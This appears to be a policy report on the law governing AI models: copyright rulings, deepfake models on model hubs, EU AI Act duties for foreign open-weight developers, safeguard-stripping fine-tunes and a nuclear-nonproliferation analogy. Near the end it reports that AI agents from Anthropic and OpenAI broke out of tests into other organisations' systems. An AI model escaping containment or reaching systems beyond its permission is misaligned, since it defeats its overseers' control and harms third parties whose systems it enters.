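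Getty's secondary copyright infringement claim failed because the judge held that Stable Diffusion was not an "infringing copy". Mondaq's *Getty fails in the UK courts in its secondary copyright infringement claims* explains that an infringing copy must be or contain a reproduction of the work, and that the judge found Stable Diffusion neither stored nor reproduced Getty's photographs. The European Audiovisual Observatory quotes her description of the weights as "purely the product of the patterns and features which they have learnt".

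Getty had not claimed that the weights contained its photographs, and there was no evidence that the model had memorised any of them. A week later, in *GEMA v OpenAI*, the Munich Regional Court had evidence that OpenAI's models had memorised the lyrics of nine songs, and it ruled that the models contained reproductions of those lyrics. The courts applied different laws, but the difference in evidence explains much of why their rulings differed. That difference also limits what *Getty* implies for privacy. The GDPR covers any information about a person, so a model could contain personal data without reproducing any of its training text.

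In December 2025 the judge in *Getty Images (US), Inc & Ors v Stability AI Ltd* (2025) gave permission to appeal, because no court had considered the question before and the answer could affect software in general. Getty took its case to the Court of Appeal in 2026 (Pinsent Masons, *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions*, 2026), and the law firm Lewis Silkin does not expect a decision until 2027 (*The Manchester Creative Industries AI Summit*, 2026). For now, a developer can avoid British copyright law by doing the copying abroad, as long as the finished model doesn't store the works.

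An Indian court has been more willing to take jurisdiction over training abroad. In July 2026 the Delhi High Court ruled on a claim by the news agency ANI that OpenAI had trained ChatGPT on its reports. OpenAI objected that its servers were outside India. According to Remfry & Sagar's *ANI v. OpenAI* (2026), the court held that storage in the United States was only the last step in a process that included access to ANI's work from India and answers to users there. The court accepted jurisdiction but refused an interim order against OpenAI.

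The argument would be weaker against the developer of an open-weight model. That developer may have collected Indian articles, but other people run the downloaded copies and produce the answers in India. Mint's *OpenAI Challenges Delhi High Court Ruling On India’s Copyright Law* (2026) reports that OpenAI appealed on 21 November, arguing that Indian copyright law does not apply to training outside India and that merely accessing content is not infringement. The court set a hearing for 5 December.

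## Content moderation law, model hubs and abusive images

Data protection and copyright claims depend largely on what a model's weights contain. Content moderation law deals with what people post online and places duties on the companies that store the posts. Governments have used it against sexual images made with AI, including fake nudes of real women and images of child sexual abuse. Because much of this material comes from open-weight image models, lawmakers have turned to the hubs that distribute models and have begun to ban some of the models.

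### How a host keeps its immunity

Under Article 6 of the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), a host is not liable for a user's illegal content if it does not know about the content, or if it removes the content promptly once it does. Article 16 requires hosts to let people report content, and a report should give the exact web address and explain why the content is illegal. If a careful reader could see the illegality without detailed legal analysis, the host counts as knowing from then on and loses its immunity if it does nothing. Article 8 bars governments from making hosts monitor everything they store.

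National law determines much of what counts as illegal. AlgorithmWatch's *How to actually protect against digital sexualized violence* pointed out that sexualised deepfakes were not yet a criminal offence in themselves in Germany, although the justice ministry was drafting a bill. The DSA also covers breaches of civil law, so a German victim could still rely on her right to her own image, but the host would find it harder to judge whether the image was illegal.

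The UK's Online Safety Act goes further than notice and removal by requiring sites where users share content to assess the risk of illegal material and take proportionate steps to keep the most serious kinds off their service. The regulator, Ofcom, can fine a company up to 10% of its global revenue. IBTimes UK's *UK Strikes Back Against AI Child Abuse With Tough New Rules* (2026) reports that in November Ofcom proposed stricter rules on child abuse material, including AI-generated images. A separate law passed in April 2026 sets a 48-hour deadline for removing intimate images, according to Osborne Clarke's *Online Safety*.

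In the United States, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act protects hosts from most liability for their users' posts, even when the hosts know about the posts. The Take It Down Act of 2025 narrows this protection. Since May 2026, platforms have had to remove an intimate image, real or AI-generated, within 48 hours of a valid request from the person it shows, and to make reasonable efforts to find identical copies. The duty covers only images, so a victim cannot use it to have a model removed.

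### Images that no host sees

All these duties fall on companies that store or share the content. If a man runs an image model on his own computer, makes a fake nude of a colleague and shows it to friends on his phone, no such company is involved. The same gap exists for text. The criminals using Tern sent their attack code from a rented machine to the German hospitals without posting it anywhere.

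Even when someone later uploads such an image, automatic detection may miss it. Many platforms use hash matching, which compares a digital fingerprint of each upload with the fingerprints of known images. A newly generated image won't be among them. Reed Smith's *UK Online Safety Act 2023* reports that, after pressure from Ofcom, several high-risk services are adopting StopNCII, a system in which victims submit fingerprints of their own images. But a victim can't submit a fingerprint of an image she hasn't seen. British border officers face the same problem. Their scan checks a phone for child abuse images in about 15 seconds, but finds only those already in a police database.

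A government can instead make it a crime to create the image. Since 6 February 2026, under the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 (Commencement No. 5) Regulations 2026*, it has been an offence in the UK to create a fake intimate image of an adult without consent, or to ask someone else to. The offence covers an image that never leaves a laptop, but the police will rarely hear about one unless its maker shows it to somebody or officers search the laptop for another reason.

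### Counting deepfake variants

Millions of people can run image models at home, but most of them get their models from a few hubs. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025), a study from the Oxford Internet Institute, counted the models built to imitate real people on two of these hubs, Hugging Face and Civitai. Civitai is an American site that specialises in image models.

Most of the models were LoRA adapters, which are small files, trained on pictures of one person or in one style, that a user loads alongside an unchanged general model. Many uploaders said they had needed only 20 photographs. The researchers first collected all 34,439 models on Civitai that uploaders had tagged "Celebrity", which had 14.9 million downloads between November 2022 and the end of 2024. Uploaders used the tag loosely, and one of the people imitated had fewer than 10,000 followers on Instagram.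 A few of the 2,804 uploaders posted many of the models. One had posted 975, while about half had posted one each.

The researchers then searched both hubs for variants of two popular open-weight families, Stable Diffusion and Flux. They dropped the rarely downloaded ones and sorted the remaining 15,349 by hand, using names and descriptions. About 2,080 imitated identifiable people, and 96% of these imitated women. Civitai had 1,884 among the 10,191 variants examined there, and Hugging Face had 197 among 5,158. The comparison is rough because the two hubs count downloads differently and the researchers filtered each hub's variants differently.

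For ethical reasons, Hawkins and colleagues did not run any of the models, so they had to infer sexual purposes from labels. Uploaders had tagged 14.5% of the "Celebrity" models "sexy" and only 0.2% "nude". These figures are probably too low, because Civitai banned sexual images of real people and an honest label could have led to a model's removal. The study also does not show how many abusive images people made. Its count of models is well supported, however. *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (2025), a University of Zurich study, separately surveyed 221,304 items on Civitai and found 33,804 adapters imitating real people.

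### Civitai's bans and its withdrawal from the UK

Until May 2025, Civitai allowed models of real people as long as the sample images on the page were not suggestive. It then changed its rules repeatedly within weeks, mostly under pressure from the companies that processed its payments. It first stopped uploaders from earning money on content showing real people and made that content harder to find, according to 404 Media's *Civitai Is Banning AI Generated Incest and Diapers*. Its card processor still dropped it, and on 22 May Civitai announced in its *Policy Update* (2025) that it would remove all models and images of real people, including innocent ones, because specialist payment companies required this before they would continue talks. 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow* reports that the company also cited new AI laws in the United States and Europe.

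Two months later, on 24 July, Civitai blocked visitors from the UK. It blamed the Online Safety Act in a notice that a forum user copied under the title *Civitai, a popular platform for hosting AI-generated images and a model repository*. It wrote that a team of its size could not manage the age checks and risk assessments, and that the Act made its staff personally liable. Ofcom (2025) keeps sites that block British users on a watchlist. Blocking makes it harder for people in Britain to download models, though a virtual private network will usually get round it. It does not stop users in other countries from making abusive images of British women.

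Card companies thus achieved in a few weeks what the DSA's notice procedure had not achieved in over a year. They could do so because Civitai needed their services, whereas an archive that gives files away and sells nothing does not need them.

### What Hugging Face removes

Hugging Face began with no public content policy. Its first terms, from May 2021, reserved the right to delete content but otherwise barely covered moderation, according to *Moderating Model Marketplaces* (2023). The company wrote fuller rules after a controversy over GPT-4chan, a language model that a user had trained on posts from the forum 4chan. The current rules, as copied in ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy* (May 2026), prohibit sexual content made without explicit consent and any sexual content involving minors.

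The rules are less clear about a model that imitates a real person but carries no sexual label. Hawkins and colleagues quote a clause against content published without the consent of the people it represents, and conclude that all such models probably break it. Later in 2025, 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* found no explicit ban on them. After Civitai's purge, users had moved more than 5,000 of the banned models to Hugging Face under names such as "Test model". Hugging Face did not answer the outlet's questions. It relies heavily on user reports, and few people will report a model whose page gives no hint of what it does.

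Hugging Face has much more control over its Spaces, which are apps that users build and the company hosts. In June 2026, the European non-profit AI Forensics tested the nine most prominent image-editing Spaces. Its *Unmoderated by Design* (2026) reports that seven returned an undressed version of an AI-generated person after one plain request. The test was small, using only one picture and one prompt. According to The Next Web, only 3% of the tools that AI Forensics audited had any moderation.

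A Space generally runs on machines Hugging Face provides, so the company could require a filter or shut the app down. A letter published by the US Congress's Joint Economic Committee (2026) asked what review such tools had received before going public. Brandstätter (2026) reported in *Hugging Face on EU radar over alleged AI-generated sexual abuse content* that the European Commission said it was examining the findings and referred to the DSA and the AI Act.

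### Offences aimed at the model

Host duties apply only to illegal content, and a model that can make illegal images has not usually been illegal itself. Section 72 of the UK's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* changes this for child abuse images. It criminalises making, adapting, possessing, supplying or offering a thing "for use for creating, or facilitating the creation of" such images. A "thing" includes a program, electronic information or a service, which clearly covers a file of weights. The maximum sentence is five years. People accused of possessing or supplying a generator have a defence if they prove that they neither knew nor had reason to suspect what it was.

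A company that only stores a user's file commits no offence if it did not know what the file was and removes it promptly once it finds out. This applies the same conditions to models as Article 6 of the DSA. On 25 August 2026, however, the official online text of the Act still marked section 72 as prospective, meaning not yet in force.

The Act also makes it an offence to make, adapt, supply or offer tools that create fake intimate images, often called nudification tools, according to Mondaq's *Online safety regime extended by Children's Wellbeing and Schools Act*. The law firm DWF lists the provisions on these tools among those that took effect on 29 June 2026. The Home Office issued guidance on the offences to the police in October.

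The EU added a prohibition to Article 5 of the AI Act that applies from 2 December 2026. It bans AI systems that generate child abuse material, or realistic intimate images of an identifiable person without their explicit consent. The ban applies to providers if such output is the system's intended purpose or a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible" outcome, according to Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026). The Slovenian regulator AKOS confirms that the ban covers using a system as well as putting one on the market.

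### A general model, an abusive variant and a foreign mirror

The offence in Britain's Crime and Policing Act 2026 covers models made for creating child abuse images. It does not apply to a company that publishes a general image model like Stable Diffusion, even though people will misuse the model. In its factsheet on the Act, the government says the offence "will not criminalise AI developers" and is aimed at people who optimise models for abuse.

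The EU ban poses a greater risk to the company, because a provider can break it without intending any abuse. The seven Spaces that undressed a person on request look like clear violations. The weights alone are harder to judge, because the ban covers AI systems, meaning roughly a model together with the software through which people use it, and many general models need an adapter or a photograph before they can depict a particular person. Regulators will also have to decide whether abuse is foreseeable when a model refuses such requests until someone fine-tunes it.

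General-purpose models matter more to image abuse as they improve. *From Celebrities to Anyone* (2026) collected 24,105 AI-made sexual images and videos from one 4chan board. About 56% of the collection, and 60% of the videos, showed people whom an automated classifier did not recognise as celebrities, though the classifier was right on only 88% of a test set. A commercial detector attributed two-thirds of the videos to Wan, an open-weight video model that can animate a single photograph, so users do not have to train a variant on the victim first. Wan's developers said they had filtered inappropriate material out of the training data, but users can fine-tune the model to restore its ability to produce such material.

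Suppose a user in Manchester fine-tunes the general model on child abuse images and uploads the result. Once section 72 is in force, he commits offences by adapting, possessing and supplying the model. Anyone in Britain who knowingly downloads it also commits an offence, and the hub must delete it on learning what it is. Under the EU ban, the variant's intended purpose is clear. But the AI Act generally exempts people who use a system for purely personal reasons, so any prosecution of a downloader in Lyon would have to rely on French criminal law.

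Purpose is much harder to prove when an adapter that imitates an actress is titled "Test model". It could be used for parody, and two of the banned models that moved to Hugging Face imitated Vladimir Putin. Investigators would need other evidence, such as the training pictures or the forum where the uploader advertised it. The code-hosting site GitHub has similar rules, under which it bans projects designed to make such images and looks at how a project is configured and marketed.

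Finally, suppose someone copies the abusive variant to a server in a country that ignores British and European requests. The British offence covers UK nationals and companies abroad, but British authorities cannot reach a foreign operator unless he travels. Ofcom can fine the site, as it fined 4chan £20,000 in October 2025 for failing to cooperate, but it may never collect the money. Reed Smith notes that Ofcom can also ask a court to make internet providers block a site that keeps breaking its duties, though not for an unpaid fine alone. EU regulators would have similar trouble collecting fines. Both legal systems then have to rely on catching the people who download the file.

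### What deleting a model from a hub achieves

Models deleted from a hub can survive as copies elsewhere. *From Celebrities to Anyone* found 1,451 sexual models among those shared on the board, nearly all through one public archive. Of the archived models, 63% had been deleted from their original hub at least once and could still be downloaded. That figure does not show what share of deleted models survive, because the archive contains only models that somebody saved. Civitai deleted at least 50,000 models of real people, and 404 Media reported about 5,000 such models on Hugging Face, about a tenth as many, though more may exist elsewhere.

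Deletion still makes a model harder to find. The 14.9 million downloads came from a site with a search box, sample pictures and popularity counts, where uploaders could earn small tips. The copies on Hugging Face don't appear in a search for the celebrity's name, so a curious teenager is unlikely to come across one, but determined users of the archive will still find them. No study has yet measured whether the number of abusive images fell after Civitai's ban.

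Hubs could do more by checking files before publication. Civitai told the child-protection group Thorn that it had blocked 400 attempts to upload models optimised for child abuse images. Hawkins and colleagues found no models on either hub designed for photorealistic pictures of minors. Hubs could also share fingerprints of deleted files, which would block exact copies but not altered ones. Anyone who generates a child abuse image when testing a model's output commits a crime, so the Crime and Policing Act lets the government authorise organisations to possess and test such models.

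These results apply only partly to frontier language models. Their weights are much harder to re-host than a small adapter, but they can be hosted openly, while an archive of abusive adapters has to hide or find a tolerant host. If Hugging Face deleted Tern, ModelScope could keep offering the same file from China, where publishing it is legal.

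## The EU AI Act and models released or modified outside Europe

The EU's AI Act places duties on the developer of a general-purpose model once the model reaches the European market, wherever the developer is based. Content moderation law, by contrast, deals with models one file at a time, usually after someone complains. The Act's duties have applied since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026.

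The Commission generally treats a model as general-purpose if it took more than 10²³ operations to train and can generate language, images or video. Training Kimi K2.5 took about 58 times that number. A model that can only transcribe speech falls outside the definition, however much compute was used to train it.

### When an upload places a model on the market

The law firm Bird & Bird explains in *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice* that a provider's duties depend on where it places the model on the market, not where it is established. A provider is whoever develops a model, or has one developed, and markets it under its own name. Placing a model on the market means supplying it in the EU for the first time in the course of a commercial activity, even free of charge.

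The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) apply this definition to model hubs. Clifford Chance's *Is the AI act any clearer with respect to GPAI models?* (2025) reproduces the relevant example, a first upload to a public hub or repository "for direct download on the Union market". The Shanghai company is the provider because it developed Tern and uploaded it under its own name, while the hub in Virginia only stores the file.

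The company could still dispute whether "on the Union market" covers every hub that Europeans can reach or only those that direct their service at Europe. It could also argue that giving weights away is not a commercial activity. That argument is weak for a firm that sells hosted access to the same model, but much stronger for a university or a hobbyist. The guidelines do not bind the Court of Justice, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them, so a developer that reads the Act more narrowly risks a lawsuit.

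A later sale can also bring the model under the Act. Suppose a Dutch firm builds Tern into a legal research tool and sells it to European lawyers. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*, a model first released elsewhere enters the EU market through such a sale, and the original developer is normally its provider. The Shanghai company would then have duties under the Act even though it took no part in the sale.

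An attack on Europe does not trigger the AI Act's duties for model providers. If the company had never supplied Tern in the EU, it would have none of these duties, even though criminals in Malaysia used Tern to attack German hospitals.

### Excluding the EU in the licence

A developer can avoid becoming a provider under the EU AI Act by clearly excluding use of its model in the EU. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #27* explains that a company that nevertheless builds the model into a system for the European market becomes the model's provider. That company would have to document training it did not carry out and would probably be in breach of the licence, so it would do better to choose another model.

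Some developers already exclude the EU in their licences. Tencent's licence for its Hunyuan-Large model, released in 2024, covers the whole world except the EU, the United Kingdom and South Korea, and forbids use outside that territory. Meta's terms for Llama 4 withhold rights from people who live in the EU and companies based there, but allow Europeans to use products that contain the model, including those sold by American companies. This makes Meta's exclusion less likely than Tencent's to satisfy the Commission.

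Even with Tencent's wording, a regulator could argue that the developer has excluded Europe in the licence but not in practice if the hub serves the file to visitors from Germany. Blocking European network addresses would make the exclusion more convincing, although users could get round the block. A licence that excludes Europeans is also not a free and open-source licence, so if the exclusion fails, the developer cannot claim the exemption for open models.

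### Duties and the open-source exemption

According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, to qualify for the exemption a developer must let anyone use, modify and distribute the model free of charge, and must publish its weights, its architecture and information on how to use it. A research-only licence does not qualify.

| Duty | Closed model | Exempt open model | Model with systemic risk, open or closed |
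|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation for authorities | Yes | No | Yes |
| Documentation for companies that build on the model | Yes | No | Yes |
| Representative in the EU, for foreign developers | Yes | No | Yes |
| Copyright policy | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Public summary of training data | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Evaluation, risk mitigation, incident reports and cybersecurity | No | No | Yes |

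Providers of models on the EU market before 2 August 2025, such as DeepSeek-R1, have until August 2027 to comply. Later releases such as Kimi K3 have no such grace period.

Developers of exempt models still have two duties, one of which is to publish a summary of the training data. This summary matters most to European companies that have to check, under the GDPR, whether the developer trained the model lawfully. Euractiv's *EXCLUSIF : L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that many developers have published only brief, vague summaries or none.

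The open-source exemption does not cover models that present systemic risk, meaning that their capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models and could do serious damage across the EU. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations presents such a risk. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching that threshold, or of learning that it will, and can argue that its model is less capable than the Act presumes. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as presenting systemic risk.

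The threshold is low enough to affect Chinese developers. Epoch AI estimates that the largest Chinese training runs used about twice the threshold number of operations. Its estimate for Kimi K2.5 is below the threshold, so that model would keep the exemption unless the Commission designated it. Training Tern took 6 × 10²⁵ operations, so the Shanghai company has to meet every duty in the table's last column.

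Several of those duties suit hosted models better than published ones. Protecting weights against theft is pointless once anyone can download them. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which companies can voluntarily follow to show compliance, therefore ends its security commitment when the weights become public. It also waives the commitment for a closed model weaker than an openly available one, much as the American AI Diffusion Rule exempted closed weights when better ones were public. Incident reporting is also difficult, because the Shanghai company would probably learn of the hospital attack from the news.

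The most useful duties for an open-weight model are those its developer can carry out before uploading it. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) note in *Beyond the Binary* that, because published weights are hard to monitor, the Code of Practice calls instead for safeguards before release, clear documentation and warnings to users. However, the Act does not require the Commission to approve a release in advance, so the developer is the first to decide whether its tests are good enough.

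*Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the Code's signatories. Meta has not signed, and none of the listed signatories is Chinese. A company that doesn't sign can show compliance in another way, but must persuade the Commission that its methods are adequate.

### The one-third rule for modified models

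Someone who fine-tunes a general-purpose model can become the provider of a new one. Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* describes the legal test as whether the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicative criterion is whether the modification took more than a third of the compute used to train the original.

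Take a model that uses 100 billion weights per token and trained on 33 trillion tokens. Its training took about 6 × 10¹¹ × 3.3 × 10¹³ = 2 × 10²⁵ operations, so the line for modifications is

2 × 10²⁵ / 3 ≈ 6.7 × 10²⁴ operations.

To cross the threshold, a developer would have to train the model on another 11 trillion tokens. A fine-tuning attack on this model using 305 million tokens, as in the attacks by O'Brien and colleagues, would take 1.8 × 10²⁰ operations, about 1/36,000 of the threshold.

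The Commission's threshold for modifying Tern is 2 × 10²⁵ operations. The fine-tuning in São Paulo took about 3 × 10¹⁸, roughly a seven-millionth of that. The programmer therefore does not become a provider under the Commission's criterion and has no duty to evaluate the derivative model, report incidents or tell the Commission that the model exists. The people who made celebrity adapters for Civitai from 20 photographs also used far less computation than any such threshold.

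Some modifiers will not know how much compute was used to train the original model. Freshfields reports that, if they cannot estimate it either, the threshold for becoming a provider is a third of 10²⁵ FLOP for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ FLOP for any other. A company could reach the lower threshold, 3.3 × 10²² FLOP, by adapting a large model to a new language. For a model with 100 billion active weights, that means training on about 55 billion tokens. A company that becomes a provider this way has duties only for the modification, so it documents the changes and the new training data but not the whole model.

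Compute is a sensible measure of how much a modifier has added to a model's abilities, but a poor measure of how much danger the modifier has created. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) explains that the Commission assesses significant change case by case and generally presumes it when a modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. A regulator could therefore argue that stripping the safeguards from a frontier model significantly changes its systemic risk, whatever the compute. But the Commission's FAQ describes modifiers as becoming providers "only in exceptional circumstances", specifically above that threshold, and a modifier accused under a stricter rule could reasonably cite this in their defence.

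A lower threshold for treating people who modify models as providers could burden the makers of the many harmless derivatives on model hubs. The Commission wanted to spare them documentation they could not afford. It would make more sense to ask the original developer to test what its model can do after a hostile user has fine-tuned it. The Act already requires providers of models with systemic risk to assess risks that arise from a model's use, and removing the safeguards is a foreseeable use of published weights. Other parts of the Act, including the ban on generating abusive images, can still apply to a derivative without making its creator a model provider.

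### The Commission's first requests

Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand documents from model providers, evaluate their models and order corrective measures. In extreme cases it can restrict a model, withdraw it from the market or recall it, as etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reports. The Commission is also building secure facilities to test advanced models itself.

Open weights make such testing easier. The Commission needs the developer's cooperation to examine a closed model, but it could download Tern and fine-tune it without asking anyone. It would still need the Shanghai company to explain what data it trained the model on and what it tested before release.

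The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, sent its first requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives the date as 29 August, but Euractiv had reported the requests by the 26th. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, told Euractiv that the Commission wanted to know how developers prevented theft of their models, how much access they gave outside evaluators, and how they monitored use after release. Other requests concerned copyright and missing summaries of training data.

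Published counts of the recipients differ. Mondaq reports that more than 30 companies received the copyright requests alone, while TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją. "Istnieje ryzyko* quotes Virkkunen as saying that about 10 companies received questions on safety and about 20 on copyright. Her figures are probably more accurate, because they fit the Commission's announcement of just over 30 recipients in total.

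At first the Commission would not say which countries the recipients of its questions came from. On 9 October, Virkkunen confirmed in an interview with Reuters that they included Chinese start-ups (Dunya News, *EU tech chief Virkkunen says AI rules can tackle rogue systems*, 2026). She did not name the start-ups or say whether the questions concerned open-weight models. This is the closest the Commission is known to have come to enforcing the Act against a foreign open-weight developer.

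The Commission has gone further with two American companies that sell closed models. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reports that it plans formal proceedings against both over incidents in the summer in which their AI agents broke out of tests and into other organisations' systems. The report relies on unnamed sources, who said the decision could slip to January. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that it had asked for information and was assessing the replies. Anthropic and OpenAI have a strong reason to answer because they have many European customers, whereas a start-up that only gives away weights has less to lose by not replying.

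### Fines and bans without European assets

A company that ignores a request receives a second one and may then be fined. Model providers can be fined up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the percentage sets the maximum only for companies with turnover above €500 million. The 7% figure given by Dunya News is instead the ceiling for practices the Act prohibits.

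The Commission can enforce its fines through the courts of the member states. If the Shanghai company has a bank account in Frankfurt or European customers who owe it money, those courts can seize those assets. If it has neither, the Commission would need help from a Chinese court, and courts generally do not collect another government's fines. Clearview AI, for example, has no European office and has long avoided paying its GDPR fines.

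The company may also want to sell hosted access in Europe later, raise money from European investors or supply a multinational that insists on legal compliance. An unpaid fine would make all of these harder. The duty to appoint a representative in the EU helps the Commission more modestly, by giving it someone who must hold the technical documentation and answer questions. But a company that ignores the Act can ignore this duty too, and the representative does not have to pay the company's fine.

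A market ban has more effect than a fine if users get the model through an intermediary that does business in Europe. The Commission could order the company to withdraw Tern, and the company could remove the file from its own page on the hub. If the company refused, the authorities could notify the hub that offering Tern breached EU law. The Digital Services Act would probably require the hub to respond, and the hub could block downloads from Europe without deleting the file worldwide. Cloud companies and software firms with European customers would also have strong reasons to stop offering Tern.

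A recall would achieve little more, because neither the company nor the hub could retrieve the copies already in Europe. The Commission can stop a foreign developer from profiting in the European market, which may persuade the developer to test its next model more carefully. But the Commission can do little about a model that is already public.

### Reach of the Californian and New York laws

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also have no exemption for foreign developers. SB 53 applies to anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, but its main duties fall only on companies with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a safety framework and report serious incidents to the state. The law counts making a model available for others to copy or modify as deploying it, so a developer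 cannot avoid the law by publishing weights. New York later revised the RAISE Act to closely resemble SB 53. The act covers frontier models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York.

The compute threshold limits the reach of both laws far more than geography does. By ChinaTalk's count, neither law would have covered any Chinese model released by October 2026, and neither would cover Tern.

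If a Chinese company crossed 10²⁶ operations, a state would still have to bring it before a court. American courts require a foreign defendant to have enough contact with the state, and paying customers in California are much better evidence of that than a free model hosted on a hub in Virginia. California can seek up to $1 million per violation, and New York can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Like the Commission, both states would struggle to collect from a company whose money is all in China.

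## The nuclear nonproliferation regime and proposals to copy it for AI

A government cannot send inspectors into a foreign AI developer's data centre unless the host country agrees. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) regularly enter nuclear plants because nearly every state has agreed by treaty to admit them. Many proposals for an international AI authority take the IAEA as their model. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history and finds that most analyses of an "IAEA for AI" also stress the agency's limits as a model.

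### From the Baruch Plan to the IAEA

In June 1946 the United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, offered to give them up under a plan that its delegate Bernard Baruch presented to the United Nations. An international authority would control uranium from the mine onwards and run every plant that could make bomb material. No member of the Security Council would be able to veto the punishment of a country that cheated. The United States would destroy its bombs only once these controls were working.

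In response to the Baruch Plan, the Soviet Union insisted that the United States destroy its bombs first and refused to give up its Security Council veto. The plan failed, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949. Boudreaux and others, whose work Hatz reviews, conclude that Moscow saw the plan as an attempt to make American dominance permanent. For the same reason, they expect rivals to reject AI proposals that lock in one country's lead.

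President Eisenhower made a more modest proposal in his "Atoms for Peace" speech of December 1953. An agency would collect nuclear material from the countries that had it and distribute it for electricity, medicine and farming. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) began work in 1957 to spread the benefits of nuclear energy and to ensure, as far as it could, that nobody used its help for military purposes. The agency never held much material, because the United States, Canada and others preferred to supply reactors and fuel directly. In 1974 India tested a nuclear device made with plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had provided for peaceful purposes.

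### The bargain of 1968

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) opened for signature in 1968 and took effect in 1970. It defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. The five that qualify are the United States, Russia (as successor to the Soviet Union), Britain, France and China. They may not help other countries get nuclear weapons. All other members promise never to acquire any and must accept inspection of all their nuclear material by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA).

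In return, the treaty recognises these members' right to civil nuclear technology and commits countries that have the technology to share it. It also obliges every member to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. Members may supply nuclear material and specialised equipment to a non-nuclear state only if the material involved comes under IAEA inspection. A country that wants nuclear power therefore has a practical reason to admit the inspectors.

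About 190 states have joined the treaty. India, Israel and Pakistan never did, and all three built weapons. The treaty treats its members unequally. ExportControls.info's *Case Studies of Illicit Procurement Networks* explains that inspections in a nuclear-weapon state cover only the facilities that the state designates. The United States and Russia have dismantled most of their Cold War warheads, but none of the five nuclear-weapon states has disarmed completely, and many other members regard this as a broken promise. According to Boudreaux and others, the superpowers could agree on the treaty only after each had become vulnerable to the other's weapons and both wanted to stop more countries from getting them.

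### How inspectors account for nuclear material

Counting bomb material works because it is scarce and hard to make. Natural uranium contains about 0.7% uranium-235, the form that sustains a chain reaction. A typical power reactor needs 3.5 to 5%, and weapons designers prefer 90% or more. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Fissile Materials Basics* describes enrichment, the process of raising this share, as the main barrier to producing uranium for weapons. Plutonium, the other main bomb material, forms inside reactors, but a country then has to separate it from intensely radioactive spent fuel.

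The IAEA's system of nuclear accounting and inspection, known as safeguards, is based partly on a unit called the significant quantity, roughly the amount of material from which someone might be able to make a bomb, allowing for losses in production. The agency's table, reproduced in a US Nuclear Regulatory Commission document, sets it at 8 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium (enriched to 20% or more). For uranium below 20%, the figure is 75 kg of uranium-235, because the material would need further enrichment.

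For each part of a plant, inspectors check a material balance:

*M* = *B* + *I* − *O* − *E*

*B* is the amount at the start of the period, *I* is what came in or was produced, *O* is what went out, and *E* is what the inspectors find at the end. *M* is the material unaccounted for. Suppose a store begins with 500 kg of plutonium, receives 300 kg and ships 250 kg. It should hold 550 kg. If the inspectors find 541 kg, *M* is 9 kg, slightly more than a significant quantity. The cause could be theft, residue in the pipes or a measurement error.

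Measurement error becomes a serious problem in large plants. If a plant processes 8,000 kg of plutonium a year and measures it to within 1%, the uncertainty is 80 kg, or ten significant quantities. Inspectors therefore also seal containers, install tamper-evident cameras and take samples for analysis.

The significant quantity also determines how often inspectors must visit, because nobody should be able to divert that amount between visits, as Moore (2025) explains in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*. The US Department of Energy uses 4 kg for plutonium. If the IAEA did the same, it would need about twice as many inspections, which a chronically underfunded agency could hardly afford, so the official figures partly reflect budgets as well as physics. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, wanted to go further and reduce the figures for bomb material by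 a factor of about eight, according to the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*.

### What the regime prevented and what it missed

In March 1963 President Kennedy warned that 15, 20 or 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. More than sixty years later, nine do. This comparison makes the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty look somewhat more effective than it was, because such warnings often counted countries that could build a bomb, many of which never decided to.

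South Africa secretly built six nuclear bombs, dismantled them around 1990, joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991 and disclosed the programme in 1993. IAEA inspectors compared its stock of enriched uranium with the production records of its enrichment plant. The treaty gave the government an accepted way to prove that it had disarmed, but the decision to disarm had more to do with the end of the wars on South Africa's borders and the approaching end of white rule.

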